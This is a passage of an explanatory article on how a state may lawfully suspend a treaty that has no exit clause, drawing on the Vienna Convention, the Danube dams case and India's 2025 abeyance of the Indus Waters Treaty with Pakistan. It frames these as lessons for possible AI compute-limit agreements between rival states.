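# Suspending a treaty that has no exit clause: India's 2025 Indus decision and AI safety agreements between rival states

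## How a state can lawfully leave or pause a treaty

In April 2025 India placed the Indus Waters Treaty, its 1960 river-sharing agreement with Pakistan, "in abeyance", although no clause in the treaty lets either country leave or pause it alone. Researchers have proposed agreements between rival states to limit the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). If rivals signed one, could one of them pause it in the same way?

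The general law of treaties applies to agreements on any subject, including rivers, missiles and computers. Termination ends a treaty for all its parties. Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is one party's permanent departure. In a treaty between two states, it has much the same effect as termination because only one party remains. Suspension pauses the duty to perform a treaty but leaves the treaty in existence. Many treaties have an exit clause, which lets a party withdraw, usually after a notice period (the time between announcing the withdrawal and its taking effect).

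In AI safety agreements, verification means the data exchanges, inspections and monitoring that parties use to check each other's compliance. Compute is the computing power that developers need to train or run AI systems. For example, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty between China and the NATO states that would cap the compute a developer may use to train a system.

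### The Vienna Convention

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on ending and pausing treaties. It came into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. Its basic rule, *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept), is that a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith (Article 26). A state may terminate, leave or suspend a treaty only on a ground found in the treaty itself or in the Convention (Article 42). A state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty (Article 27), and breaking off diplomatic relations generally does not change its treaty obligations (Article 63).

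The simplest ground is consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty by following the treaty's own procedure, or at any time if all the parties agree. Article 54 sets this rule for termination and withdrawal, and Article 57 sets it for suspension.

Under Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the evidence shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 56 covers only permanent withdrawal. The Convention has no equivalent rule that lets one party pause such a treaty by giving notice, so a state that wants to do this without the other side's consent must rely on Articles 60 to 62.

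Article 60 covers material breach, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. In a treaty with more parties, the others may terminate or suspend it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the breaching state. Any innocent party may also suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind where one state's breach radically changes the position of every other party. A cap on compute would probably be such a treaty, since each state's restraint makes sense only while its rivals also hold back.

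Article 61 applies when a state can no longer perform a treaty because something indispensable to carrying it out has permanently disappeared or been destroyed, such as a river that has dried up. If the impossibility is temporary, it justifies only suspension. A state cannot use this ground if its own breach caused the impossibility.

Article 62 allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but in practice it applies in very few cases. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the duties still to be performed. A state can never invoke the article if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change. Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet the test if a state outside it gained a realistic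 chance of building more advanced AI than the states inside it. A court would probably not call that change unforeseen, since people were already writing about it before any such treaty existed.

Two further provisions limit how a state may use these grounds. Under Article 44, it must normally invoke a ground against the whole treaty, and can invoke it against particular clauses only if they are separable and the other side's consent did not rest on them. Article 60 is an exception because it allows partial suspension. Under Article 45, a state that learns of a breach or a changed circumstance but continues to treat the treaty as in operation may lose the right to invoke that ground later.

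Articles 65 to 67 set out the procedure, which is based on a duty to act in good faith. A state that wants to be released from a treaty must give notice, consult and negotiate with the other side before it treats itself as free.

The Convention binds only states that have joined it, and only for later treaties. India has never joined, and the Indus treaty is older than the Convention. But many of the Convention's rules are also customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally because they follow it in the belief that they must. The leading authority on which articles count as custom is *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), in which the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main judicial body, ruled on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The Court held that Articles 60 to 62 reflect custom "in many respects", and noted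 that both countries accepted Articles 65 to 67 as generally reflecting it. It made no such finding about Articles 54, 56 and 57, but it treated the Danube treaty's lack of a termination clause much as Article 56 would. Because nothing showed that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, and the treaty set up a long-lasting joint investment, a party could end it only by agreement or on the Convention's limited grounds.

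Ayan K. De, a Delhi arbitration lawyer, points out in *The ‘Abeyance’ of the Indus Water Treaty* that India has relied on the Convention in a maritime boundary arbitration with Bangladesh. He argues that this weakens any claim that the rules do not apply to a country that never signed.

### Countermeasures

A state with no ground for suspending a treaty may still have an excuse for not performing it. One possible excuse is that it is taking a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop its own unlawful act. Countermeasures fall under the law of state responsibility, which governs the consequences of breaking an obligation, including what a state owes if it stops performing a treaty without a proper ground. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice distinguished this law from treaty law, which determines whether a treaty is in force and whether a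 party has properly suspended or ended it.

A valid suspension under Article 60 lifts the duty to perform for as long as it lasts, while a countermeasure leaves the duty in place and only excuses the failure to meet it, so performance must resume once the other side complies. Countermeasures can, however, address a wider range of grievances. The judges held that only a material breach of the treaty itself can justify ending it under Article 60, but that a violation of another treaty or of general international law may justify countermeasures. A state whose complaint lies outside the treaty's subject therefore has to rely on countermeasures and accept their conditions.

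The judgment contains four:

- The measure must answer an earlier wrongful act by another state, and be directed against that state.
- The injured state must first have called on the other to stop or to make reparation.
- The effects must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of the rights at stake.
- The purpose must be to bring the wrongdoer back to compliance, and the measure must therefore be reversible.

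For the last condition, De cites Article 49(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The Commission is the UN body of lawyers that works to codify international law. Its articles are not a treaty, though De regards them as arguably customary law.

### The Danube dams

In their treaty of 16 September 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would create a large reservoir, and a bypass canal would carry water from it through Czechoslovak territory to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. A second dam, downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary, would add 158 megawatts and even out the river's flow, because Gabčíkovo was meant to release water in bursts when electricity demand was highest. The treaty describes the works as "single and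 indivisible", and the two states were to finance, build and operate them on an equal footing.

Work began in 1978. In February 1989 the two governments agreed, at Hungary's request, to speed it up. On 13 May the Hungarian government suspended the works at Nagymaros because of intense criticism at home, and commissioned environmental studies. It extended the suspension to Dunakiliti in July and abandoned Nagymaros in October. According to the International Court of Justice, the Gabčíkovo dam was 85 per cent complete in spring 1989 and the Dunakiliti dam 90 per cent, but at Nagymaros the builders had put up only some dykes and a coffer-dam (a temporary wall that keeps a building site dry).

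Czechoslovakia asked Hungary many times to resume work. When talks failed, it turned to Variant C, a plan that did not need Hungarian help. The plan was to build a new dam at Čunovo, where both banks of the river were Czechoslovak, about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti. Construction started in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary sent a note terminating the 1977 treaty with effect from 25 May. That October Czechoslovakia closed off the river and sent 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal.

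Hungary and newly independent Slovakia agreed in 1993 to take the dispute to the Court, after mediation by the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union. The two states asked whether Hungary had been entitled to stop work in 1989, whether Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build and operate Variant C, and what legal effect the 1992 notice had.

### Why Hungary's pleas failed

Hungary argued that it had suspended certain works but not the treaty itself. The judges rejected this distinction because Hungary had shown that it was unwilling to comply with at least some of the treaty's provisions, and had thereby made the indivisible system impossible to complete. On this reasoning, a government cannot avoid the rules on suspension by calling its action something else.

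Hungary's main defence for stopping work in 1989 was necessity, under the law of state responsibility. A state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and if it did not help to cause the situation. Among other things, Hungary feared for Budapest's drinking water, two-thirds of which came from wells along the river. The judges agreed that a country's environment can be an essential interest, but they rejected the defence. They found the dangers long-term and uncertain; a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in 1989 that it did not know enough about the consequences. The judges said a distant peril can count as imminent only if it was already clear at the time that it was certain and inevitable. Hungary also had other, more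 expensive ways to respond, such as treating the river water or regularly discharging gravel to protect the riverbed. And it had helped to bring about the situation by asking for faster construction only three months before it stopped work.

Even a successful plea of necessity would not have ended the treaty. Necessity excuses a state from responsibility while the emergency lasts. The treaty may be dormant during that time, but it still exists, and the state must perform it again once the emergency ends. Hungary had also accepted that it would owe compensation whether or not its plea succeeded.

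Hungary also tried to justify its 1992 termination by arguing that the treaty had become impossible to perform, because its object, a joint investment compatible with environmental protection, had permanently disappeared. The International Court of Justice did not decide whether a legal arrangement can be an "object" under Article 61, but it found that this arrangement had not disappeared. Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the 1977 treaty, on water quality, nature and fishing, let the two countries renegotiate the balance between economy and environment at any time. If joint operation was no longer possible, that was originally because Hungary had not built most of its share, and a state cannot rely on an impossibility it caused.

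The argument from changed circumstances had more factual support. Between 1977 and 1992, communist rule had ended in both countries, the project had become less profitable, and environmental science and law had advanced. The judges considered these changes separately and together, and found them insufficient. Political conditions were relevant when the treaty was made, but they were not tied closely enough to its purposes of electricity, flood control and shipping to be an essential basis of consent. Any fall in profits was too small to radically transform the parties' duties. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had clauses designed to accommodate it. An ordinary worsening of relations between two states is therefore unlikely to meet the test, since the fall of both signatory governments and their economic system did not.

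Hungary's claim of material breach failed largely because Hungary gave notice of termination before the breach happened. Czechoslovakia did not violate the treaty by building Variant C on its own soil, but only by diverting the water in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Hungary had also given six days' notice, which is hard to reconcile with any duty to consult and negotiate. The judges added that Hungary's own earlier wrongdoing had led to the diversion, so Hungary would have prejudiced its right to terminate even if the timing had been better.

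Hungary also argued that new requirements of environmental law prevented it from performing the treaty. The judges replied that Articles 15, 19 and 20 allowed the parties to bring the new standards into the project by agreement, so the standards were a subject for negotiation and did not entitle either party to end the treaty. Hungary's last argument was that both states had repudiated the treaty by their conduct, and that a treaty between two states cannot survive this. The judges agreed that both sides had broken the treaty, but noted that they had also carried out much of it at great cost. They worried about the precedent, because if mutual violations were enough to end such a treaty, a party could set it aside without the other's consent.

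The judges voted fourteen to one that Hungary had not been entitled to stop the works, and eleven to four that its notice had not terminated the treaty. The Court's president, Stephen Schwebel, was among the four.

### Why the diversion failed as a countermeasure

Czechoslovakia lost on the diversion even though Hungary had wronged it first. Slovakia argued mainly that Variant C was lawful because it did roughly what Hungary had agreed to in 1977. The judges replied that Hungary had agreed to a diversion under joint control and with shared benefits, which Variant C did not provide. They found by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build Variant C, but by ten to five that it had not been entitled to put it into operation.

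As a fallback, Slovakia argued that Variant C could also be seen as a countermeasure. The International Court of Justice found that it met the first two conditions, because it responded to a wrongful act by Hungary and followed repeated requests to resume work. But the Court held that it was disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and used most of its water for its own benefit, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Hungarian bank. Hungary had not forfeited its basic right to an equitable share of the river by breaking the treaty. Having found the diversion disproportionate, the Court saw no need to decide whether it was reversible, so the judgment gives little guidance on how easily a state must be able to undo a countermeasure.

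### What became of the project

The judgment left the 1977 treaty in force. The judges told the two states to negotiate in good faith on how to achieve the treaty's objectives, to set up joint operation of the dam on Slovak territory unless they agreed otherwise, and to compensate each other for the damage each had caused.

On 3 September 1998, within a year of the 1997 judgment, Slovakia asked the International Court of Justice for an additional judgment, saying that Hungary was unwilling to carry out the first. The two governments then resumed their talks and sent the Court periodic reports for almost two decades. Slovakia dropped its request in June 2017 and Hungary did not object, but both kept the right to ask the Court to rule on how to execute the 1997 judgment (International Court of Justice, press release, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*, 2017). *Gabčikovo-Nagymaros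 Project Case Judgment* (Köböl-Benda, 2023), a report on an anniversary conference in Budapest, still describes the matter as not definitively settled, though it also lists the case as pending, which overlooks the events of 2017.

In April 1995, while the case was running, Hungary and Slovakia made an interim deal that set an annual average flow of 400 cubic metres per second for the old riverbed. The deal was due to lapse fourteen days after the judgment, but the figure has remained in use. When drought lowered the Danube in August 2026 and Hungary asked for more water, Slovakia's environment minister, Tomáš Taraba, refused and called 400 cubic metres per second his country's international obligation, according to the Slovak television channel ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026). The low river had by then forced Hungary's Paks nuclear power plant to cut its output. Hungary's foreign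 minister, Anita Orbán, said that Slovakia had promised to maintain the agreed flow and to give priority to additional water for Hungary if rain reached Slovakia first, according to Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary*.

Hungary and Slovakia each lost in court over a step they had taken alone, but each has kept the main thing it wanted from that step. Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros, and Slovakia still runs Gabčíkovo. On 31 August 2026 the Slovak side signed a contract worth more than €465 million to replace the Gabčíkovo station's turbines over ten years, according to ta3's *Gabčíkovo čaká modernizácia za stovky miliónov, potrvá desať rokov* (2026).

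## The Indus Waters Treaty and India's decision of April 2025

The Danube treaty had no termination clause, so the judges had to infer from other evidence whether its parties had meant to allow an exit. India and Pakistan settled that question in the text of the Indus Waters Treaty, which stays in force until the two governments ratify another treaty that ends it.

### The bargain of 1960

The partition of British India in August 1947 drew a border across the Indus river system and left India upstream. The two countries made a first agreement on the waters in Delhi on 4 May 1948, but Pakistan denounced it on 23 August 1950, according to a legal analysis in the Bhutanese newspaper Kuensel (2026) that India's embassy in Bhutan posted on its website. In early 1951 David Lilienthal, who had chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US federal dam-building agency, proposed that India and Pakistan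 develop the basin jointly with the World Bank's help. The Bank's president, Eugene Black, put the idea to both prime ministers that September. The negotiations nearly collapsed several times before the governments signed the treaty in Karachi on 19 September 1960.

The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, and Pakistan the three much larger western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. Pakistan receives 80.52 per cent of the system's water, according to a report summarised by the Indian news agency IANS in *Indus Water Treaty Future Tied to Pakistan Terror Cessation* (2026). Many Indian commentators therefore call the treaty generous to Pakistan, or lopsided.

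The western rivers flow through Indian-administered territory before they reach Pakistan. India must let them flow, but may use them for purposes the treaty lists, including generating power at "run-of-river" hydroelectric plants. These plants may hold back only a small working volume of water and cannot store a season's flow. The restrictions matter to Pakistan because dams give an upstream country some control over when water arrives downstream. Pakistan has told arbitrators that India could harm it by filling reservoirs when farmers need water, opening gates to cause floods, or releasing a mass of sediment at once. It has repeatedly contested the designs of Indian plants.

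The World Bank also signed the treaty, but only for limited purposes such as finance and dispute settlement, and it does not guarantee either country's share of the water. The same day, the Bank and Pakistan signed the *Indus Basin Development Fund Agreement* (1960) with Australia, Canada, West Germany, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States to pay for new waterworks in Pakistan.

India and Pakistan each appoint a commissioner, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission, which examines any question about the treaty first. If the commissioners cannot agree, the matter may go to a Neutral Expert, an engineer who decides listed technical questions, or to a Court of Arbitration, a panel of lawyers and engineers. The two countries disagree about when one may call for a Court of Arbitration without the other's consent.

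### The final clauses

Article XII sets out how the treaty can be changed or ended. Under paragraph 3, the two governments may modify the treaty's provisions through "a duly ratified treaty concluded for that purpose". Under paragraph 4, those provisions "shall continue in force until terminated by a duly ratified treaty" of the same kind. The treaty does not mention suspension, and it has no security exception, a clause that would let a party set aside its duties to protect its national security.

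These clauses protect the treaty better than silence would, because they make it hard to argue that the parties meant to allow withdrawal. But they give each country a veto over any change, however old the treaty becomes. Article XII sets no date for a review, and paragraph 3 does not require a government to negotiate when the other asks.

### India's requests to renegotiate

India's requests grew out of a dispute over two of its plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration to rule on their design and operation. That October India asked the World Bank to appoint a Neutral Expert to decide much the same questions. The Bank appointed one in October 2022, and a Court of Arbitration began work a few months later. India objected to the Court and has refused to take part.

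On 25 January 2023 India sent Pakistan a notice under Article XII(3) seeking to modify the treaty. Officials told The Wire, an Indian news site, that the two parallel processes had "compelled" India to act. They said the aim was to give Pakistan 90 days to enter talks and "rectify the material breach", and to update the treaty with the lessons of 62 years, according to Sandeep Dikshit in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. They did not say what those lessons were. India set the 90-day deadline itself, since Article XII contains none. The arbitration began two days after the notice, and the Pakistani side called the notice an attempt to divert attention from it, according to a brief from Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies, ISAS (2023).

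India sent a broader notice on 30 August 2024, citing "fundamental and unforeseen" changes in circumstances, according to The Week's *India serves notice to Pakistan demanding review of Indus Water Treaty* (2024). That wording closely follows the Vienna Convention's test for a fundamental change of circumstances. The changes India listed were population growth, environmental concerns, the need for clean energy and persistent cross-border terrorism. India also wanted to reconsider how the treaty settles disputes, according to The Tribune's *India serves notice on Pak, seeks review of Indus Water Treaty*.

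*Legal Implications of India's Notices to Pakistan on Indus Water Treaty*, from the Pakistani institute ISSRA, lists only these two notices, while Ruth Gamble, a researcher at La Trobe University in Australia, describes the August 2024 notice as India's fourth request since January 2023. None of the requests led to formal talks. By the end of August 2024, India had already made nearly every argument it would use after the Pahalgam attack.

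### The statement and the letter

On 22 April 2025 attackers killed 26 people and injured others at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir. The next day India's foreign secretary announced measures chosen by the Cabinet Committee on Security. Officials had briefed the committee on what the foreign secretary called the attack's "cross-border linkages". One measure placed the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance with immediate effect until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for ...".

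On 24 April 2025 the top civil servant in India's water ministry, the Ministry of Jal Shakti, sent his Pakistani counterpart a five-paragraph letter giving three grounds for suspending the treaty. The Court of Arbitration reproduced the letter in its June 2025 ruling, the *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025).

- **Changed circumstances.** India cited "significantly altered population demographics", the need to develop clean energy faster, and other changes in the assumptions behind the sharing of the waters. This ground repeated the 2024 notice and had no connection with the attack.
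- **Terrorism.** India wrote that good faith is fundamental to a treaty, and accused Pakistan of sustained cross-border terrorism against Jammu and Kashmir. It added that the resulting insecurity had "directly impeded" its full use of its rights under the treaty.
- **Refusal to negotiate.** India said that Pakistan had not responded to its request for negotiations and was therefore in breach of the treaty. It also mentioned "other breaches" without identifying them.

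On 8 May, India's foreign secretary also accused Pakistan of putting up "legal roadblocks" to almost any project India tried to build.

The letter omits the condition India had announced the day before, sets no end date, and does not explain what Pakistan could do to have the treaty restored. The announcement and the letter also suggest different aims. If the problem is terrorism, India should resume performance once the terrorism stops, but a problem of population and energy could be solved only by a new bargain over the water. Pakistan accused India before the arbitrators of using the Pahalgam attack to press for a renegotiation.

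The arbitrators observed that India had not invoked the Vienna Convention's rules on suspending treaties or the law of countermeasures. It had also avoided the word "suspension". Invoking either set of rules would have meant accepting its conditions. In India Foundation's *India’s IWT Abeyance* (2025), the Indian lawyer Ninad Deshpande argues that India chose the word "abeyance" deliberately. Because it is not a formal term in the treaty or the Convention, he writes, it let India put pressure on Pakistan while keeping room for diplomatic and legal manoeuvre. Indian officials have not always kept to the distinction. In June 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, said, "We have suspended the Indus Waters Treaty and kept it in abeyance", according to IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026).

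### Pakistan's reply

Pakistan answered the letter on 8 May 2025, during the military strikes the two countries exchanged from 6 to 10 May. The head of its water ministry wrote that "abeyance" was not a term in the international law of treaties and that India's meaning was unclear. Pakistan saw no legal basis for abeyance and considered the treaty to be in full force under Article XII(4).

Pakistan also condemned terrorism, rejected India's accusation as baseless and objected to its "attempted linkage" with a water treaty. Linkage means making compliance with a treaty depend on a dispute about something else. Pakistan wrote that India could bring a claim under Article IX if it believed Pakistan had broken the treaty, and that Pakistan would agree to set up a Court of Arbitration urgently to hear the claim. It denied ever refusing to discuss India's concerns, and said it was still complying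 with the treaty and expected India to do the same. On 26 April, Pakistan's prime minister had offered to join a "neutral, transparent and credible investigation" into the attack.

According to Pakistan, India had not replied to this letter by 11 June. The offer of arbitration was unlikely to appeal to India, which was already refusing to take part in the existing proceedings. The two governments also contradict each other about the earlier requests. The lack of formal talks for more than two years casts some doubt on Pakistan's claim that it was always open to discussion. But being slow to renegotiate is different from breaking the treaty, and India did not identify a provision that required Pakistan to negotiate.

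### India's case

India's own documents are short, so much of the argument for its decision comes from later speeches, briefings and articles by Indian lawyers. The argument has three main points.

The first concerns goodwill. In the treaty's preamble, the two governments say they are fixing their rights "in a spirit of goodwill and friendship". India's ambassador to the United Nations, Parvathaneni Harish, said in May 2025 that India had signed in that spirit and that Pakistan had violated it through terrorism. Deshpande makes the legal argument that goodwill was an essential basis of India's consent and that decades of state-sponsored attacks have removed it. An Indian source said that "Good faith cannot coexist with terror" (quoted in Jacob, 2026, *Will not be functional in present form*), and officials stressed that India had honoured the treaty even during wars.

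India's compliance during wars is evidence of its restraint, but it also weakens the claim that the treaty depends on friendship, since the treaty worked for decades without it. *India, the Indus Waters Treaty, and the Limits of Good Faith* (Parthiban Babu and Sai Ramani Garimella, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) takes India's position seriously but points out that the treaty was designed to work regardless of political and military tensions. In their view, India would have to show that Pakistan's conduct had made the treaty unworkable in practice, not only that it had destroyed trust. The letter's claim that insecurity impeded India's use of its rights comes closest to meeting this standard, because India's plants on the western rivers are in the region under attack, but India did not name any project that terrorism had delayed.

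The second point is that India had no other way to change an outdated treaty. Pakistan has the larger share of the water and a veto over any change, so it has little reason to renegotiate. Indian officials also told Jacob that Pakistan had challenged almost every Indian hydropower project on the western rivers, including Salal, Baglihar, Kishenganga, Ratle and Pakal Dul, and had turned routine technical questions into long and costly international disputes. The dispute over Kishenganga and Ratle has been running since 2016, although some of the delay comes from having two processes at once, and India asked for the second.

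The Kuensel article argues that Pakistan could not lawfully start an arbitration alone, because a "dispute" arises under the treaty only when both commissioners agree that it does or when the Neutral Expert says so. It adds that Pakistan may have committed a material breach by skipping these steps. The Court of Arbitration had already rejected India's objections to its competence in July 2023, so this argument persuades only those who share India's view that the Court is illegitimate.

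The grievance about the veto is easier to understand than the legal claim based on it. Ravindra Pratap (2026), in *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan*, observes that India seems determined to modify the treaty, which the treaty expressly allows, but that doing so would be politically difficult. A party that wants to change a treaty but cannot get the other side's consent has a motive to stop performing it, whether or not the law permits this.

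The third point is that holding the treaty in abeyance puts pressure on Pakistan without bloodshed. Deshpande calls it a signal that India will use every tool of statecraft, including its treaties, to protect its security. The Week's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), an opinion article, describes the measure as leverage over Pakistan and a message to voters at home. Both acknowledge that India does not yet have the infrastructure to hold back or divert much of the western rivers' water. The immediate pressure therefore came mainly from uncertainty about what India might do later.

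India began military strikes two weeks after it announced the suspension, so the suspension did not replace military force. Deshpande calls the suspension both "punitive" and a legitimate countermeasure, but a lawful countermeasure cannot be punitive.

Babu and Garimella offer the most cautious defence. They suggest that India should present its decision as temporary non-performance, a political signal short of leaving the treaty. They compare it to Russia's 2007 suspension of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. They argue that India's case is strongest if the measure is proportionate and reversible, and India continues to respect the general duties of an upstream state. This defence depends on India being willing to resume the treaty.

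### The condition for resuming

India's condition of April 2025 contains no test that Pakistan could pass. India has not said what evidence would be "credible", who would assess it or how Pakistan could show that a change of policy was irrevocable. In practice, India would decide whether Pakistan had met the condition. Pakistan also denies supporting terrorism, so a formal promise to stop would look like an admission that it had done so.

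Indian officials have repeated the condition many times, but some have suggested that meeting it would not be enough. In 2025 India said it would never restore the treaty and would divert the water for its own use, according to *Hague court orders India to ‘let flow’ Western River waters for Pakistan*. The Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported that India's water minister, C.R. Patil, said on 10 June 2026 that not a drop of water would flow to Pakistan. Less than six weeks later, officials dismissed the idea that India intended to cut off supplies, calling it part of a Pakistani "victim narrative", according to Hindustan Times' *Indus Waters Treaty won’t work in present form as Pakistan backs terror* (2026).

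Those officials were briefing journalists in July 2026, and accounts of what they said differ on whether the existing treaty could be revived. In Jacob's version, the treaty "will not be functional in its present form" unless Pakistan acts credibly and irrevocably against terrorism, which implies that such action could still revive it. In Moneycontrol Hindi's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), government sources said that the treaty was unlikely to return in its current form and that any future agreement on sharing the rivers would depend on Pakistan ending terrorism permanently. On this account, Pakistan would have to meet that condition even to get a new treaty, which would probably be less favourable to it.

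India has not announced a permanent exit. According to Business Today's *Indus Waters Treaty won’t operate in current form* (2026), it was not actively considering withdrawal but reserved the right to terminate any treaty against its interests, although Article XII gives it no such right. At the United Nations two days later, India returned to its original position that the treaty would stay suspended for as long as Pakistan used cross-border terrorism as state policy, according to IANS's *Indus Treaty to remain in abeyance until cross-border terror ends* (2026).

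On 31 August 2026 the Court of Arbitration ruled that India's declaration of abeyance had no legal effect, according to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling*. India's foreign ministry replied that the Court had no jurisdiction over "India's sovereign decisions" and that the treaty remained in abeyance, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The two governments have not found another way to discuss the matter. On 22 November Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Masood Malik, said he had received no invitation to discuss the treaty with India, according to IANS's *Pak Minister deflects questions on his Indus Waters Treaty remarks* (2026).

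## What happened to the river data after April 2025

So far, India's suspension has affected what Pakistan knows about the western rivers more than the amount of water it gets from them. India could stop sending data and refuse inspections immediately, but it could not hold back much of the water in three large rivers without dams and tunnels that take years to build. Some of the information had stopped arriving well before April 2025.

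### What the treaty requires the two countries to share

The Indus Waters Treaty has its own verification system. Most of its duties bind both countries, but they matter more to Pakistan because it is downstream.

- Under Article VI, each country sends the other daily figures for river levels and flows, for water entering and leaving reservoirs, and for withdrawals by government canals. The figures go out monthly, at most three months after the end of the month they cover. With them, Pakistan can work out whether a fall in the river came from the weather or from an Indian dam.
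- Under Article IV(8), each country passes on, as far in advance as practicable, what it knows about floods and unusually large reservoir releases that may affect the other. This gives people downstream time to leave and engineers time to adjust their own dams.
- Under Annexure D, India sends Pakistan the design of a new run-of-river plant at least six months before it starts building in the river. Pakistan then has three months to object, according to a list of treaty duties published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. It can therefore object before India has poured any concrete.
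- Under Article VIII, the two commissioners meet at least once a year as the Permanent Indus Commission and tour the rivers every five years. They also inspect a particular site promptly if either of them asks, so Pakistani engineers can check whether a plant matches its drawings.

Monthly figures that may be three months old are useful for checking compliance, but they arrive too late to serve as a warning. Either country may therefore request more frequent delivery of the data it needs for day-to-day operations.

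India has also given Pakistan more data than the treaty requires. Its Ministry of Water Resources wrote, in a note that includes crop figures for 2011–12, that India sent Pakistan flood data from 1 July to 10 October every year "as a gesture of goodwill". According to the same note, the Commission had held 110 meetings and made 117 tours by then.

### What stopped, and when

In June 2025 India's foreign ministry said that India was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" under the treaty while it was in abeyance, according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension*. Those obligations include every duty listed above.

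The fullest account of what India stopped doing comes from Pakistan's commissioner, Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, who spoke at a government seminar in Islamabad on 30 June 2026. The Express Tribune's *We are talking about our lifeline, not a treaty* (2026) and Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026) both covered the seminar. According to the Peoples' Review article, Shah said that Pakistan had continued to send its own data and had asked for meetings, inspections and information about projects, but that India had not responded. He had written to his Indian counterpart four times since April 2025 about sudden changes in the Chenab, most recently the night before the speech, without an answer. Shah speaks for one side, but his account is consistent with India's statement that it no longer owes Pakistan anything under the treaty.

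Shah also said that much of this had begun earlier. The Commission last met in May 2022, and India's monthly data had been overdue since August 2023, twenty months before the Pahalgam attack. The Week (2026) reports that in 2024 India suspended all Commission meetings and insisted on direct negotiations over changes to the treaty. India was therefore already withholding routine cooperation to press for new terms while it still accepted that the treaty was in operation, and in April 2025 it made this withholding its declared policy.

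Not every gap in Pakistan's records is due to the suspension. Complaints about information on Indian plants began long before it. In a filing published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Pakistan traces them to a letter its commissioner wrote on 7 May 1962 about a small plant on a stream called the Billing Nallah.

### Flood warnings through diplomats

India still sent Pakistan flood warnings in 2025, but by a different route and with less information. On 24 August 2025, the Indian High Commission in Islamabad sent Pakistan's foreign ministry a note about the Tawi, a tributary of the Chenab that runs through Jammu. The note gave the river, the site, the time of the reading (10 a.m.) and the words "high flood", according to Arab News' *India warns Pakistan of flood despite suspension of Indus water-sharing treaty*. It was the first known official contact between the two countries since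 the fighting in May, according to Outlook India's *India Alerts Pakistan Of Possible Tawi Floods, Bypasses Indus Waters Commission*.

An Indian official told The Wire that India had not used the commissioners because the treaty was in abeyance. Other Indian sources said India had sent the warning on "humanitarian grounds". More alerts followed as heavy rain forced Indian operators to release water from large dams, according to Outlook Business' *India Warns Pakistan of Flood Risk on Humanitarian Grounds*. By then, authorities in Pakistan's Punjab province had evacuated more than 150,000 people.

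Pakistan's foreign ministry objected that the treaty required India to send such warnings through the Commission. The Week (2025) reported that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn called the alerts for the Tawi and Sutlej "skeletal". Earlier alerts had forecast how much water would come and when, but these included little more than the fact that the flood was high. Punjab's disaster agency still used the first note to warn the districts of Gujrat and Sialkot that the Chenab might rise.

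ISSRA's *Implementing the Indus Water Treaty's Data-Exchange Regime* argues that compliance depends on what data a country sends, how often and through which channel, and that India's diplomatic alerts therefore appear to conflict with Articles VI and VIII. The complaint about content is stronger than the one about the channel. A warning without volumes or timings is hard to act on, and India presumably had better information than it sent. Article VIII makes the commissioners the regular channel, but it also allows a government to take up a particular question directly with the other.

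India described the alerts as humanitarian, which let it warn people of a flood without conceding that it had a duty to do so. Pakistan received some of the information the treaty requires India to share, but on India's terms and with no assurance of further warnings.

### The swings in the Chenab

Pakistan collects some river data itself. It measures the Chenab at Marala, a barrage (a low dam with gates) just inside its border. The gauges there show how much water arrives but not why the amount has changed.

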